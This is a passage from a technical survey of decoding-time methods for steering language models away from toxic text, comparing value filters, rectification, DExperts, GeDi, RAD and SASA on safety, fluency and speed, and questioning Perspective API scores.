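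The tilt depends on the difference between two tokens' values, while multiplication depends on their ratio. The tilt is therefore weakest after a very risky opening, where nearly every continuation is toxic and the values are all small. If two tokens have values of 0.02 and 0.01, multiplication doubles the odds in favour of the better one, but the tilt with λ = 5 raises them by only 5 percent. If the values are 0.9 and 0.45, multiplication again doubles the odds, while the tilt multiplies them by more than nine. Replacing V with log V in the exponent would avoid this weakness, because the weight would become V to the power λ, the form GeDi uses.

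Value-augmented sampling uses the same tilt. To save computation, Han and colleagues calculate values only for the base model's most likely tokens. They give all other tokens the average of those values so that they stay available.

### One token or the whole text?

Mudgal and colleagues define their objective one token at a time and point out that this is more restrictive than optimising whole texts. It assumes that the base model writes everything after the current token without steering. Han and colleagues present the same formula as the solution for whole texts, where the goal is the highest average reward for a given KL divergence between complete responses. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Q♯* that the formula does not always achieve this goal.

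For whole texts, the correct weight for a token is the average of exp(λr) over the base model's possible continuations, where r is the final reward. The tilt averages the reward first and then takes the exponential, which gives a different number unless the outcome is already certain. If the reward is 1 for acceptable text and 0 for toxic text, the correct weight is

V e^λ + (1 − V) = 1 + V(e^λ − 1).

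This weight rises linearly with V rather than exponentially. Under strong steering (large λ), the 1 hardly matters and the whole-text optimum approaches plain multiplication, whereas the exponential tilt approaches always picking the safest-looking token.

In the table, the whole-text optimum with λ = 5 leaves A at 21 percent because later steps can still avoid a toxic ending, and only 0.7 percent of finished texts are toxic. The tilt with the same λ cuts A to 3 percent because it does not account for risk adjustments at later steps. It therefore reduces variety to gain safety that those steps could have provided.

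For a yes-or-no outcome, the correct weight depends only on V and λ, so anyone with a value network can apply this weight without retraining. Zhou and colleagues' method, also called Q♯, learns the whole distribution of final rewards, so it can also handle graded rewards. It trains on texts that the steered model begins and the base model finishes, so that its estimates are accurate for the kind of text it will be used on. On school mathematics problems, Q♯ was more accurate than controlled decoding and value-augmented sampling while departing less from the base model. In a path-finding task, controlled decoding did about as well as Q♯.

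In Mudgal and colleagues' experiments, the token-by-token tilt did little to make chat responses more helpful and harmless. Working in blocks gave much better results. The base model writes several continuations of, for example, 32 tokens, the program keeps the one with the highest value, and the process repeats. In a test that rewarded long answers, choosing among 6 blocks at a time worked about as well as choosing the best of 50 complete answers. Noisy value estimates may partly explain why blocks worked better than single tokens. The value network picked the response that people preferred only 63 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for a model trained to score complete responses, and a block gives the network more new text to score than a single token does.

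### Adding the value to the base model's score

ARGS adds a weighted reward to the score of each of the top k tokens:

score(v) = LM(v | x) + w · r(x, v).

Khanov and colleagues also propose a version that samples from a softmax of the scores instead of choosing greedily. They describe LM(v | x) only as the model's output for the token. If that output is a logit or log probability, sampling tilts the model's distribution exponentially, with λ = w.

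If the base model's term in the score is a probability, as in Einbinder and colleagues' account of ARGS, and V is the reward, the greedy version would switch from A to B in the example once w exceeded 0.36. With log probabilities, w would have to reach 0.99. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so with w = 2, a gap of more than 0.5 in value outweighs any difference in the base model's probabilities, and only the restriction to the top k tokens keeps out nonsense. In Khanov and colleagues' tests, the average reward rose with w up to a point and then fell, and responses became less relevant to the prompt when w was too large.

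### Removing every token below a cut-off

Einbinder and colleagues replace these gradual changes with a simple test. Their value filter removes every token whose value is below a cut-off c and rescales the others:

q(v) = P(v | x) / Z if V(x, v) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of the tokens that remain. Of all the distributions that avoid tokens below c, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model's.

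In the example, an exponential tilt with λ = 5.3 would reach the same 10 percent risk as a cut-off of 0.3, with a slightly smaller KL divergence (0.75 instead of 0.84). The filter has the advantage of changing nothing when every candidate is above the cut-off. Suppose two equally likely tokens have values of 0.99 and 0.90. The filter leaves them equally likely, but a tilt with λ = 5 changes their probabilities to 61 and 39 percent, although both tokens are fairly safe.

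This advantage depends on keeping λ fixed. Einbinder and colleagues also derive a tilt that chooses λ anew for each token, just large enough to bring the average value up to c. It leaves the probabilities unchanged when the average is already at least c. The versions they compare with the filter use a fixed λ.

Filtering provably can't lower the chance of acceptable text. The value of the text so far, meaning its chance of ending acceptably, is the average of its possible values one token later. If that average is at least c, removing values below c can't lower it. If the average is below c, every token that remains has a value above the average. The full proof starts at the last token and works backwards, so it covers filtering at every step. It also follows that any text the filter can reach has a chance of at least c of ending acceptably.

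With exact values, the same reasoning shows that the filter never produces toxic text, as long as at least one first token passes the test. A finished text has a value of 0 if it is toxic and 1 if it isn't, so any cut-off c above 0 removes every token that would complete a toxic text. The filter also can't run out of tokens after the first step, because the value of the text so far is the average of the next values, and if that average is at least c, at least one of the next values must be too. Multiplying by exact values also prevents toxic text, so the two rules would differ only in which acceptable texts they produce. Any toxic text that either rule produces in practice comes from errors in the values.

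Multiplication and the exponential tilt also have the filter's guarantee that safety can't fall. Both multiply probabilities by a weight that never decreases as the value rises, which can't lower the average value, so the same backward proof covers them.

### Unnecessary interventions

Einbinder and colleagues' main argument for the filter is that it mostly leaves acceptable text unchanged. They call an intervention unnecessary if it changes a text that would have been acceptable without it. Such a change can make the text less helpful or less fluent without making it safer. The value filter intervenes unnecessarily when the value falls below c partway through a text that would have been acceptable.

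Let p be the chance that the base model's response to a given prompt is acceptable. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, among the responses that would have been acceptable, the share the filter disturbs is at most

c / (1 − c) × the average of (1 − p) / p,

where the average is over the prompts of those responses. If p is 0.9 for every prompt and c is 0.3, this gives 0.43 × 0.11, or about 4.8 percent. If p is 0.5, the bound rises to 43 percent, and once c is as high as p, it reaches 100 percent and says nothing. The bound is therefore most useful for prompts that rarely lead to toxic text, which are also the prompts where needless changes would affect the most people.

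Multiplying by exact values would do even better by this standard. It produces the same distribution as letting the base model finish each text and replacing only the toxic ones, which leaves every acceptable text unchanged. The argument for using the filter instead of multiplication therefore depends on the values being inexact.

### Why the bound holds

The proof treats writing as a fair game in which a player starts with a stake of 1. Each token multiplies the stake by the token's probability among texts that will end toxic, divided by its probability among texts that will end acceptably. This ratio averages 1 among acceptable texts, because multiplying it by the token's probability among acceptable texts gives the token's probability among toxic texts, and those probabilities add up to 1.

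This stake is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. A martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k, a result called Ville's inequality.

By Bayes' rule, the stake equals the current odds of a toxic ending divided by the odds at the start. If p is 0.9, the odds start at 1 to 9. For the value to fall to 0.3, the odds must rise to 7 to 3, which is 21 times as high. The chance that the value ever falls that far in a text that ends acceptably is therefore at most 1 in 21, or about 4.8 percent, however long the text is.

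A learned estimate may not behave like a fair game, in which the expected next value equals the current one. Suppose that at each token of an acceptable text, the estimate has an independent 1 percent chance of falling below c by mistake. Over 200 tokens, this would happen at least once in 87 percent of texts.

Calibration can restore a guarantee without improving the estimates. The user collects responses that the base model wrote and a judge found safe, and records the lowest estimate in each. The filter would have disturbed exactly those responses whose lowest estimate was below the cut-off c, so the user can count them for any c and pick the highest c that keeps their share within a target α. This procedure, called conformal risk control, includes a small correction for the number of responses. With 860 safe responses and a target of 5 percent, for example, the cut-off may disturb at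 most 42.

The guarantee holds for any value network, as long as future prompts and responses resemble the collected ones. With a poor network, the user must choose a lower cut-off, so the network's errors reduce safety instead of causing more unnecessary interventions. But the guarantee applies only on average. If one sensitive subject accounts for a tenth of acceptable responses, the filter could disturb half of those and none of the others, and the overall rate would still be 5 percent.

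### What the experiments found

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, with prompts from the safety datasets HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. They compared it with ordinary sampling, ARGS, controlled decoding, and CARDS, which approximates the exponential tilt by proposing tokens and rejecting some. All the steering methods used the same value estimates.

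A version of Llama 3.1 8B both labeled the value network's training data and judged whether responses were safe, which probably makes every steering method look safer than an independent judge would. The judge agreed with the researchers on 91 percent of a sample of 280 responses. "Unsafe" here includes instructions for crimes as well as abusive language, which is broader than the usual definition of toxicity.

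The filter's responses were much closer to the base model's than the other methods' responses were. On HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, the filter combined safety with helpfulness about as well as the other methods, and sometimes better, but it had no such advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. The helpfulness judge counted any refusal of a harmful request as unhelpful, so the test itself created some conflict between the two goals.

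The safety results also show how much safety the filter loses by keeping unnecessary interventions rare. The table gives the share of safe responses when the filter considers up to 40 candidates per token, with standard errors between 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points.

| Target rate of unnecessary interventions, α | HH-RLHF | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 84% | 86% |
| 5% | 83% | 86.5% |
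| 25% | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 90% |
| 65% | 96% | 92.5% |
| 85% | 96% | 95% |

With a target of disturbing 5 percent of the responses that were already safe, the filter made no measurable difference to safety. Clear gains on both datasets appeared only at a target of 45 percent. The actual rates closely followed the targets, so the calibration worked as intended. But the value network couldn't separate safe from unsafe responses well enough to prevent much harm at a low rate of intervention. Although it ranked responses well, its probabilities were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average.

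Some interventions also turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and the paper gives three examples. In one, the base model explained that making a crack pipe was illegal and dangerous, while the filtered response went on to describe how one is made.

To save computation, the program first draws a single token from the base model and keeps it if its value is high enough. If the token fails, the program draws the other candidates and keeps the first one that passes. If none passes, it takes the one with the highest value. This fallback was usually rare, but its rate was about 70 percent on HH-RLHF with a target of 85 percent. Using 80 candidates instead of 10 made no clear difference to safety or helpfulness.

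### Does the filter tolerate bad estimates better?

In theory, errors affect the filter only if they move a token across the cut-off. In the five-token example with a cut-off of 0.3, A has the closest value, at 0.20, so errors smaller than 0.1 change nothing. A slightly larger error could let A back in, raising its probability from 0 to 54 percent. The filter is thus very robust when few values are near the cut-off, but it can be fragile when a likely token is close to it. The exponential tilt changes more smoothly, and by Einbinder and colleagues' bound, errors of 0.1 can shift at most 24 percent of the probability when λ is 5.

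To test this, the researchers added random noise to the value estimates, at four strengths and on all three datasets, and compared the filter with controlled decoding. The filter had the higher share of safe responses in 14 of 15 settings, counting the runs without noise, but it was already ahead on all three datasets before they added any. From no noise to the strongest noise, its share of safe responses on PKU-SafeRLHF fell from 93.5 to 87.5 percent, while controlled decoding stayed at 79.5 percent. On BeaverTails, the filter lost 3 points and controlled decoding lost 1.5. The filter held up better than controlled decoding only on HH-RLHF.

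The test shows that the filter stayed safer than controlled decoding when the estimates were noisy, but not that noise harmed the filter less. The researchers ran controlled decoding at λ = 0.2, its weakest setting, so that both methods had the same target for average value. At that strength, a difference of 1 in value changes the odds between two tokens by only 22 percent, so noise could have little effect on which token controlled decoding chose.

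The tested version of the filter also can't run on a hosted model, because its value network takes the base model's hidden states as input. For a hosted model, the filter would need a separate network that takes the text as input, as in value-augmented sampling. The filtering rule and the calibration would stay the same, but the estimates might be less accurate.

### How close does rectification come to a value filter?

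Rectification already has a separate network of this kind, and its threshold ε removes the same tokens as a value filter with c = ε, except any whose value is exactly ε. The filter keeps the remaining tokens in their original proportions, while rectification still applies its limit, (V − ε) / (1 − ε), to them.

Capping probabilities at this limit often gives the same result as the filter. With ε = 0.3, a token with a probability of 10 percent exceeds its limit only if its value is between 0.30 and 0.37. For a token with a probability of 50 percent, the range extends to 0.65. The methods therefore differ mainly when the base model strongly prefers a token of moderate value. Suppose one token has a probability of 90 percent and a value of 0.4, and the only alternative has a value of 0.95. The filter keeps the split at 90 to 10, but capping and rescaling changes it to 59 to 41, which reduces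 the risk from 55 to 37 percent.

Capping isn't always the safer choice. If the likely token has a value of 0.8 and the alternative 0.4, capping lowers the first token's probability from 90 to 88 percent and raises the second's from 10 to 12, so the average value falls from 0.760 to 0.751. The proof that safety can't fall therefore doesn't extend to this version of rectification, even with exact values.

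It does extend to the version that multiplies each probability by its limit, because the limit never decreases as the value rises. That version is less like a filter, since it changes the ratio between the probabilities of any two remaining tokens with different values. A filter with a cut-off of 0.3 leaves a token with a value of 0.31 unchanged, but multiplication gives it a weight of only 0.014.

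The bound on unnecessary interventions also applies to rectification, but only to the tokens it deletes, not to the changes it makes to the others. The same is true of calibration, which would let users set ε without trial and error. A user could collect safe texts from the base model, record the lowest value of 1 + Q in each, and choose ε so that rectification would have deleted a token in no more than, say, 5 percent of them.

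## How much toxicity do these methods remove, and what do they cost?

Most of the experiments used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that a small auxiliary model can prevent most of the toxic text generated from ordinary prompts, but the wording became less predictable and generation usually took two to four times as long. In later tests on models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, steering still reduced toxicity, though by less when the prompts were themselves abusive.

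### DExperts and GeDi on GPT-2

Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on their 10,000 non-toxic openings. They generated the standard 25 continuations per opening, using top-p sampling at p = 0.9, and measured the perplexity of the continuations with GPT-2 XL.

| Method | Openings that led to toxic text at least once | Perplexity | Seconds per continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
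| No steering | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.09 |
| PPLM (1,000 openings) | 51.8% | 32.6 | 25.39 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.25 |
| DExperts, small experts | 11.8% | 38.2 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, medium experts | 12.5% | 32.5 | 0.24 |
| DExperts, large experts | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.33 |

If every prompt had been equally likely to lead to a toxic continuation, DExperts with small expert models would have cut the share of toxic continuations from about 2.9 to 0.5 percent.

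Larger experts made the text more fluent but didn't remove more toxicity. Training the large expert and anti-expert together took about sixteen hours on one graphics processor, compared with about three hours for the small pair.

GeDi's high perplexity may be partly due to its settings. Liu and colleagues used the recommended ones, which include a very high exponent (ω = 30) and a penalty on repeated words. Both can push a model toward unusual wording, so the result doesn't show that GeDi's way of scoring tokens itself hurts fluency.

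### Rectification on GPT-2

Rectification was tested with toxic openings, non-toxic openings and no opening. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. "Up to four drafts" is a simple alternative to steering, explained below.

| Method | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings | No opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no steering | 83.2% | 32.3% | 13.9% |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 58.7% | 11.5% | 5.7% |
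| Rectification, ε = 0.1 | 60.3% | 16.8% | 9.4% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.3 | 36.9% | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.4 | 18.5% | 6.0% | 1.1% |
| Up to four drafts | 32.2% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.3, and up to four drafts | 9.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Rectification, ε = 0.4, and up to four drafts | 4.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The paper isn't entirely clear about which model produced these figures. Its introduction reports the fall from 83.2 to 18.5 percent for GPT-2 XL, but its table and discussion of the results give it for GPT-2, which is about a thirteenth of the size.

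Much of the effect depends on the threshold ε. With ε = 0.1, rectification did no better than self-debiasing on toxic openings and did worse on non-toxic ones. It did better than self-debiasing only at thresholds that removed more tokens.

The developers also tested GPT-2 XL on 1,225 openings that reliably lead models to produce toxic text. They generated continuations with beam search and counted the share that were toxic. To check fluency, they measured how well each steered model predicted WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

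| Method | Toxic continuations | Threats | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, no steering | 61.1% | 16.2% | 17.5 |
| Self-debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 6.7% | 21.4 |
| Rectification, ε = 0.1 | 23.8% | 8.7% | 17.6 |
| Rectification, ε = 0.2 | 16.3% | 9.6% | 18.5 |
| Rectification, ε = 0.3 | 10.1% | 8.3% | 21.6 |
| Up to four drafts | 17.4% | 7.1% | not given |

At about the same perplexity, rectification with ε = 0.3 left a third as much toxicity as self-debiasing. Wikipedia articles contain little abuse, so a rise in perplexity on them roughly indicates unnecessary intervention. The rise from 17.5 to 21.6 means the steered model gave the actual next token about a fifth less probability on average.

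Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 more than halved toxicity overall but barely changed the share of threats. This supports the developers' suspicion that their toxicity classifier was trained on too few threats. If the classifier labels a threat as acceptable, the auxiliary model learns that the words leading to it are safe. It then estimates a high chance of an acceptable ending after those words, so a stricter threshold doesn't remove them.

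### Writing another draft instead of steering

The simple alternative is a form of rejection sampling. The base model generates a continuation, and a classifier scores it for toxicity. If the score is above 0.01, the model generates another, up to four in total. If all four score above 0.01, the program keeps the one with the lowest score.

This method beat rectification at every threshold tested on non-toxic openings, while on toxic openings it beat rectification with ε = 0.3 but not with ε = 0.4. It also needs only the base model's output text, so it requires much less access than steering.

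Using a classifier to pick the least toxic of four drafts works best on milder openings. Suppose each draft independently has a 20 percent chance of being toxic and the classifier never makes a mistake. All four drafts will then be toxic only 0.16 percent of the time, so the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 attempts falls from nearly 100 percent to 4 percent. But if each draft has a 50 percent chance of being toxic, the chance over 25 attempts is still 80 percent.

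This also explains why combining the two methods worked best. Steering makes an acceptable draft more likely, and the classifier catches many of the remaining failures. For example, if steering lowers the risk that each draft is toxic from 50 to 20 percent, then with four drafts per attempt, the chance of at least one toxic result over 25 attempts falls from 80 to 4 percent.

The computation needed for redrafting depends on how often drafts pass. If half of all drafts pass, the model writes 1.9 on average, and if a tenth pass, it writes 3.4. Toxic openings often require all four drafts, according to the rectification paper. For GPT-2, redrafting may still take no more computation than steering, because the auxiliary model used for steering is the same size as the base model and roughly doubles the computation. For a base model with billions of parameters, running a small auxiliary model once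 per token takes much less computation than writing a second draft.

Drafting also delays the response, because the program has to finish and check a draft before showing any of it, even if it generates all four at once. With steering, the program can display each word as the model generates it.

### What human judges noticed

Rectification's developers showed people pairs of continuations for 150 of the hardest openings, one from rectification with ε = 0.3 and one from self-debiasing with λ = 100. The judges found rectification's text less toxic in 26.6 percent of pairs, more toxic in 15.3 percent, and tied in 58 percent. That is about 40 pairs against 23, and a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in twenty. The judges saw almost no difference in grammar or coherence. Agreement about toxicity was moderate on the 50 examples that three people rated.

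Rectification's advantage over self-debiasing was smaller with human judges than the automatic scores implied. If 10.1 percent of rectification's texts and 29.5 percent of self-debiasing's were toxic, and the two were independent, rectification should have won 27 percent of the pairs and lost 7 percent. The wins matched this estimate, but the judges reported twice as many losses. They may have noticed differences between texts on the same side of Perspective's threshold, or abuse that Perspective missed.

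To evaluate DExperts, Liu and colleagues had three raters compare each of 960 pairs of continuations from 120 non-toxic openings. The raters found DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 "10% more often than the other way around", and equally fluent. This gap is much smaller than the fall from 52 to 13 percent in the automatic test, mainly because the raters compared single continuations instead of the worst of 25. Most of GPT-2's continuations of non-toxic openings were already harmless. The raters also more often judged DExperts the less toxic when comparing it with GeDi, PPLM and a version of GPT-2 with further training.

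Neither study measured how much of the original meaning survived, which can matter as much as grammar. In one of the hardest prompts, an angry speaker opens a window, and GPT-2 XL continued it with the speaker swearing at someone. When rectification started at the first new token, the story itself changed, and the speaker instead threw a piece of paper out of the window. When it started just before the swearword, the speaker still yelled, and only the language changed, with "[bleep]" replacing the swearword.

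### Putting the methods on one scale

The rectification paper's table for non-toxic openings lists DExperts at 11.8 percent and rectification at 6.0 percent, but the two figures aren't comparable. The DExperts figure matches the one Liu and colleagues had published for GPT-2 Large, which started at 52.0 percent, whereas the GPT-2 in the rectification test started at 32.3 percent. The proportional reductions are close, at 77 percent for DExperts and 81 percent for rectification. The tests also used different sampling rules, top-p for DExperts and top-k for rectification.

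Deng and Raffel provide a better comparison. Perspective API had changed since the earlier tests, so in 2023 they rescored the output of several methods with a single version of it. The results below are all for GPT-2 Large on non-toxic openings. For RAD, β is the steering strength and k is the number of candidate tokens.

| Method | Openings that led to toxic text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.7% | 11.3 |
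| GeDi | 5.5% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 2.1% | 32.4 |
| Rectification | 1.4% | 25.1 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 50 | 1.4% | 13.1 |
| RAD, k = 50, β = 50 | 1.1% | 17.6 |
| RAD, k = 20, β = 300 | 0.1% | 20.0 |

With moderate steering, RAD removed about as much toxicity as rectification, and both removed slightly more than DExperts. RAD removed almost all of the toxicity when the steering was stronger.

RAD's advantage in fluency is less certain. The table gives DExperts the same perplexity that Liu and colleagues reported, but it gives unsteered GPT-2 a perplexity of 11.3 instead of their 25.5, so the figures can't all come from the same setup. Relative to their own baselines, DExperts raised perplexity by 27 percent and RAD with k = 20 and β = 50 raised it by 15 percent. RAD still does better, but by much less than the raw perplexities of 13.1 and 32.4 suggest.

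The sampling rule alone can change perplexity a lot. At β = 50, increasing RAD's candidates from 20 to 50 raised perplexity by 35 percent and hardly changed toxicity. Ko and colleagues measured a perplexity of only 6.6 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, although they reported the same top-p setting and the same model for computing perplexity as Liu and colleagues. Perplexity is therefore useful for comparing steering strengths within one experiment, but not for ranking methods across papers.

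### Larger base models

Deng and Raffel also steered Meta's original LLaMA models with the same small auxiliary model, which has 124 million parameters. The table shows the share of non-toxic openings that led to toxic text, with perplexity in brackets.

| Base model | No steering | RAD, β = 100 | RAD, β = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 21.2% (12.9) | 7.2% (15.1) | 1.6% (30.0) |
| LLaMA 13B | 20.4% (11.8) | 7.3% (13.8) | 1.7% (29.8) |
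| LLaMA 33B | 21.0% (10.8) | 7.6% (12.8) | 1.9% (28.6) |
| LLaMA 65B | 21.5% (10.4) | 8.1% (12.3) | 1.9% (28.6) |

The size of the base model made little difference. The auxiliary model steered a model 500 times its size almost as well as one 56 times its size. Bringing the share of toxic continuations below 2 percent more than doubled perplexity. It also made the continuations of each opening more alike, and for the 65-billion-parameter model the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.80 to 0.70. The mismatch between GPT-2's and LLaMA's tokens may be partly responsible.

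*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication of DExperts, also found a large effect. The share of outputs with a toxicity score of at least 0.5 fell from 4.2 percent to zero. These percentages are far lower than those in the tables above because they are shares of individual outputs, not of openings.

### Does access to hidden states help?

Ko and colleagues compared RAD with SASA, their own method, which steers a model using its hidden states. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B on non-toxic openings and on the challenging set, with perplexity in brackets.

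| Method | Non-toxic openings | Challenging openings |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 19.0% (5.1) | 97.4% (5.3) |
| RAD, β = 100 | 6.9% (5.7) | 76.5% (5.9) |
| RAD, β = 500 | 2.7% (6.4) | 49.9% (7.3) |
| SASA, β = 50 | 5.4% (7.0) | 68.6% (6.8) |
| SASA, β = 500 | 2.1% (7.6) | 44.7% (7.2) |

On non-toxic openings, RAD balanced low toxicity and fluency better than SASA. With RAD, 2.7 percent of openings still led to toxic text at a perplexity of 6.4, compared with 5.4 percent at a perplexity of 7.0 with SASA. On the challenging openings, SASA did slightly better at full strength, but both methods still produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts on nearly half of them.

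Hidden states helped more with the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the challenging openings, SASA cut its toxic share from 89 to 17 percent. At a perplexity of about 7.4, the average maximum toxicity was 0.28 with SASA and 0.41 with RAD. Ko and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model's hidden states more informative about toxicity. If so, someone with access only to a tuned model's output may be missing a useful signal.

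DSCD, the method of Dong and colleagues, also needs the hidden states. They tested it mainly on SafeEdit, a dataset of adversarial requests, and measured the share of answers a classifier judged safe. The average share across several kinds of attack rose from 58 to 66 percent for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 42 to 58 percent for Qwen2 7B Instruct. These figures cover harmful answers in general, so they can't be compared with those for RAD or rectification.

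### Toxic openings and a model that rewrites

Toxicity is harder to remove when the opening is toxic, because the base model tends to continue in the same tone. Shang, Cheng and colleagues, in *From Chaos to Cure* (2026), tested this by replacing the toxic parts of openings with neutral wording, without steering GPT-2 XL itself. The model's responses became less toxic.

They used this effect to train a one-billion-parameter model called the Detoxifier. For each training example, a program found the toxic words in an opening, and an instruction-tuned model replaced them while preserving the meaning. The base model then continued both the original and cleaned openings. The Detoxifier learned to turn the response to the original opening into one that fitted the cleaned opening. In use, the base model writes a response, then the Detoxifier rewrites it. The full method, called MAAD, needs only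 text from the base model, so it is not a form of next-token steering.

Shang and colleagues compared it with several other methods on 10,000 random openings from RealToxicityPrompts and on 5,000 highly toxic ones. The table shows the share of openings that led to toxic text at least once in 25 attempts.

| Base model | Random: no steering | Random: DExperts | Random: MAAD | Toxic: no steering | Toxic: DExperts | Toxic: MAAD |
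|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 58% | 26% | 7% | 92% | 53% | 24% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59% | 26% | 6% | 96% | 54% | 26% |
| OPT 6.7B | 69% | 29% | 7% | 98% | 65% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 28% | 6% | 97% | 61% | 25% |

DExperts had a similar effect on all four models, which suggests that its results weren't specific to GPT-2. It cut the toxic share by more than half on random openings but by less than half on the most toxic ones. On random openings, it raised perplexity from 34 to 56 for Llama 2 and from 44 to 72 for Mistral. It also made the responses less similar in meaning to their openings.

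MAAD did much better, but the comparison favours it because Shang and colleagues trained the Detoxifier on other openings from RealToxicityPrompts, whereas Liu and colleagues trained DExperts on online comments. MAAD's responses also had a lower perplexity than the unsteered models' responses, 25 instead of 34 for Llama 2. This doesn't necessarily mean that they were better written, because a Llama model wrote the final text using a sampling rule that excludes unlikely tokens, and another Llama model measured its perplexity.

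If a small model can rewrite a finished response this well, users who don't need to see text as it appears may have little reason to steer generation by adjusting probabilities. The closest test would be to train an auxiliary model for steering on the same openings as the Detoxifier and compare the two.

### Access and speed

The table lists the measured times relative to the same model without steering. Each row comes from a single experiment with its own hardware and software.

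| Method | What it needs from the base model | Base model | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts, small experts | Next-token probabilities | GPT-2 Large | 2.0 |
| GeDi | Next-token probabilities | GPT-2 Large | 2.9 |
| DExperts, large experts | Next-token probabilities | GPT-2 Large | 3.6 |
| RAD, without reusing calculations | Probabilities of the top candidates | GPT-2 Large | 2.6 |
| RAD, without reusing calculations | Probabilities of the top candidates | Llama 2 7B | 1.9 |
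| SASA | Hidden states | GPT-2 Large | 1.4 |
| SASA | Hidden states | Llama 2 7B | 1.1 |
| DSCD, faster version | Hidden states from several layers | Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| PPLM | Hidden states and gradients | GPT-2 Large | 270 |

DSCD's timings are for complete answers. Steering can change the length of an answer, which may explain why one model seemed to become faster. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) avoids this problem by timing each token. Its method, which also changes hidden states, raised the time per token for Mistral 7B by about 3 percent, from 16.5 to 16.9 milliseconds. Methods that read internals can be this fast because the base model has already done most of the computation.

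The number of arithmetic operations predicts these delays poorly. By Deng and Raffel's estimates, GPT-2 small needs about an eighth of the arithmetic of GPT-2 Large, so two small experts should add about a quarter to the total. In Liu and colleagues' test, adding the two experts doubled the time. One likely reason is that a model has to compute its layers one after another, and GPT-2 small has a third as many layers as GPT-2 Large, so running two small models in turn takes longer than their size suggests.

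The same caution applies to Deng and Raffel's estimate that RAD adds only 3 percent to the computation LLaMA 65B requires. The real delay could be larger, though it should still be proportionally much smaller than for GPT-2. RAD also has to store intermediate results for every candidate in memory, which limits how many texts a processor can generate at once. In Ko and colleagues' test on Llama 2 7B, RAD raised memory use from 15.5 to 16.7 gigabytes.

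Troshin and colleagues' single-run version of RAD avoids much of this extra computation and still needs only the base model's top logits. Both this version and rectification run GPT-2 small once per token. Judging by Liu and colleagues' timings for two small experts, that would make GPT-2 Large take about one and a half times as long.

In the 2026 replication, DExperts took about 2 seconds to write 20 tokens, several times longer than in the original test. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* describes this delay as a significant barrier for chatbots and autocomplete. Shang and colleagues also found DExperts slow, at 5.3 seconds in a test with 25 openings, compared with 3.3 for GeDi and 3.1 for MAAD. They gave no time for the unsteered model, so their test doesn't show how much delay each method adds.

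## Can the toxicity scores be trusted?

Nearly all the results in the previous section depend on scores from Perspective API, which Jigsaw built to help websites moderate comments. The scores are good enough to show that steering reduces open abuse, because human raters generally see the same trend. The scores are much less reliable for comparing results from different years, and they are often wrong for text by or about minority groups.

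### How Perspective became the standard judge

Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew (2023) that the team was thinking about people talking to each other, and researchers later began using the tool on generative models. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to help evaluate language models, and another 29 used it to filter the models' training text.

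Hartmann and colleagues attribute Perspective's success largely to convenience and Google's reputation. Perspective was free and returned scores in about a tenth of a second. It also detected hate speech in real-world text better than academic models did, though still poorly. Once RealToxicityPrompts and HELM (a large public comparison of language models) adopted it, researchers needed it to compare their results with earlier ones.

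### What a score leaves out

Perspective scores a short text without information about who wrote it, who it was written to, or what came before. Hartmann and colleagues report that it processed only the first 501 characters, or about 90 words. That is enough for a 20-token continuation, but it leaves most of a long chat answer unscored.

The definition of toxicity is also inconsistent. Jigsaw's public version requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its annotators could label a comment toxic for either reason. Rude comments don't always drive people away. In one experiment, hiding toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

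A toxicity score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90 percent chance that a text is toxic, although Gehman and colleagues treated the scores as probabilities. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic. Suppose that in such a collection, nine out of ten texts scoring 0.9 are toxic. If only 3 percent of a model's texts are toxic, a text with that score has a 22 percent chance of being toxic. If steering lowers the toxic share to 0.5 percent, the chance falls to 4 percent, so more effective steering leaves a larger share of false alarms among the remaining high scores.

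In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) detoxified a model with 1.4 billion parameters by filtering its training data, redrafting its output and applying PPLM. At least three people rated each of 300 texts per setting. The raters agreed that these methods reduced toxicity, but after the strongest treatments, they judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be not toxic. The standard test also produces some false alarms, because stopping after 20 tokens can cut a harmless word down to "ass".

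### The same texts, scored again

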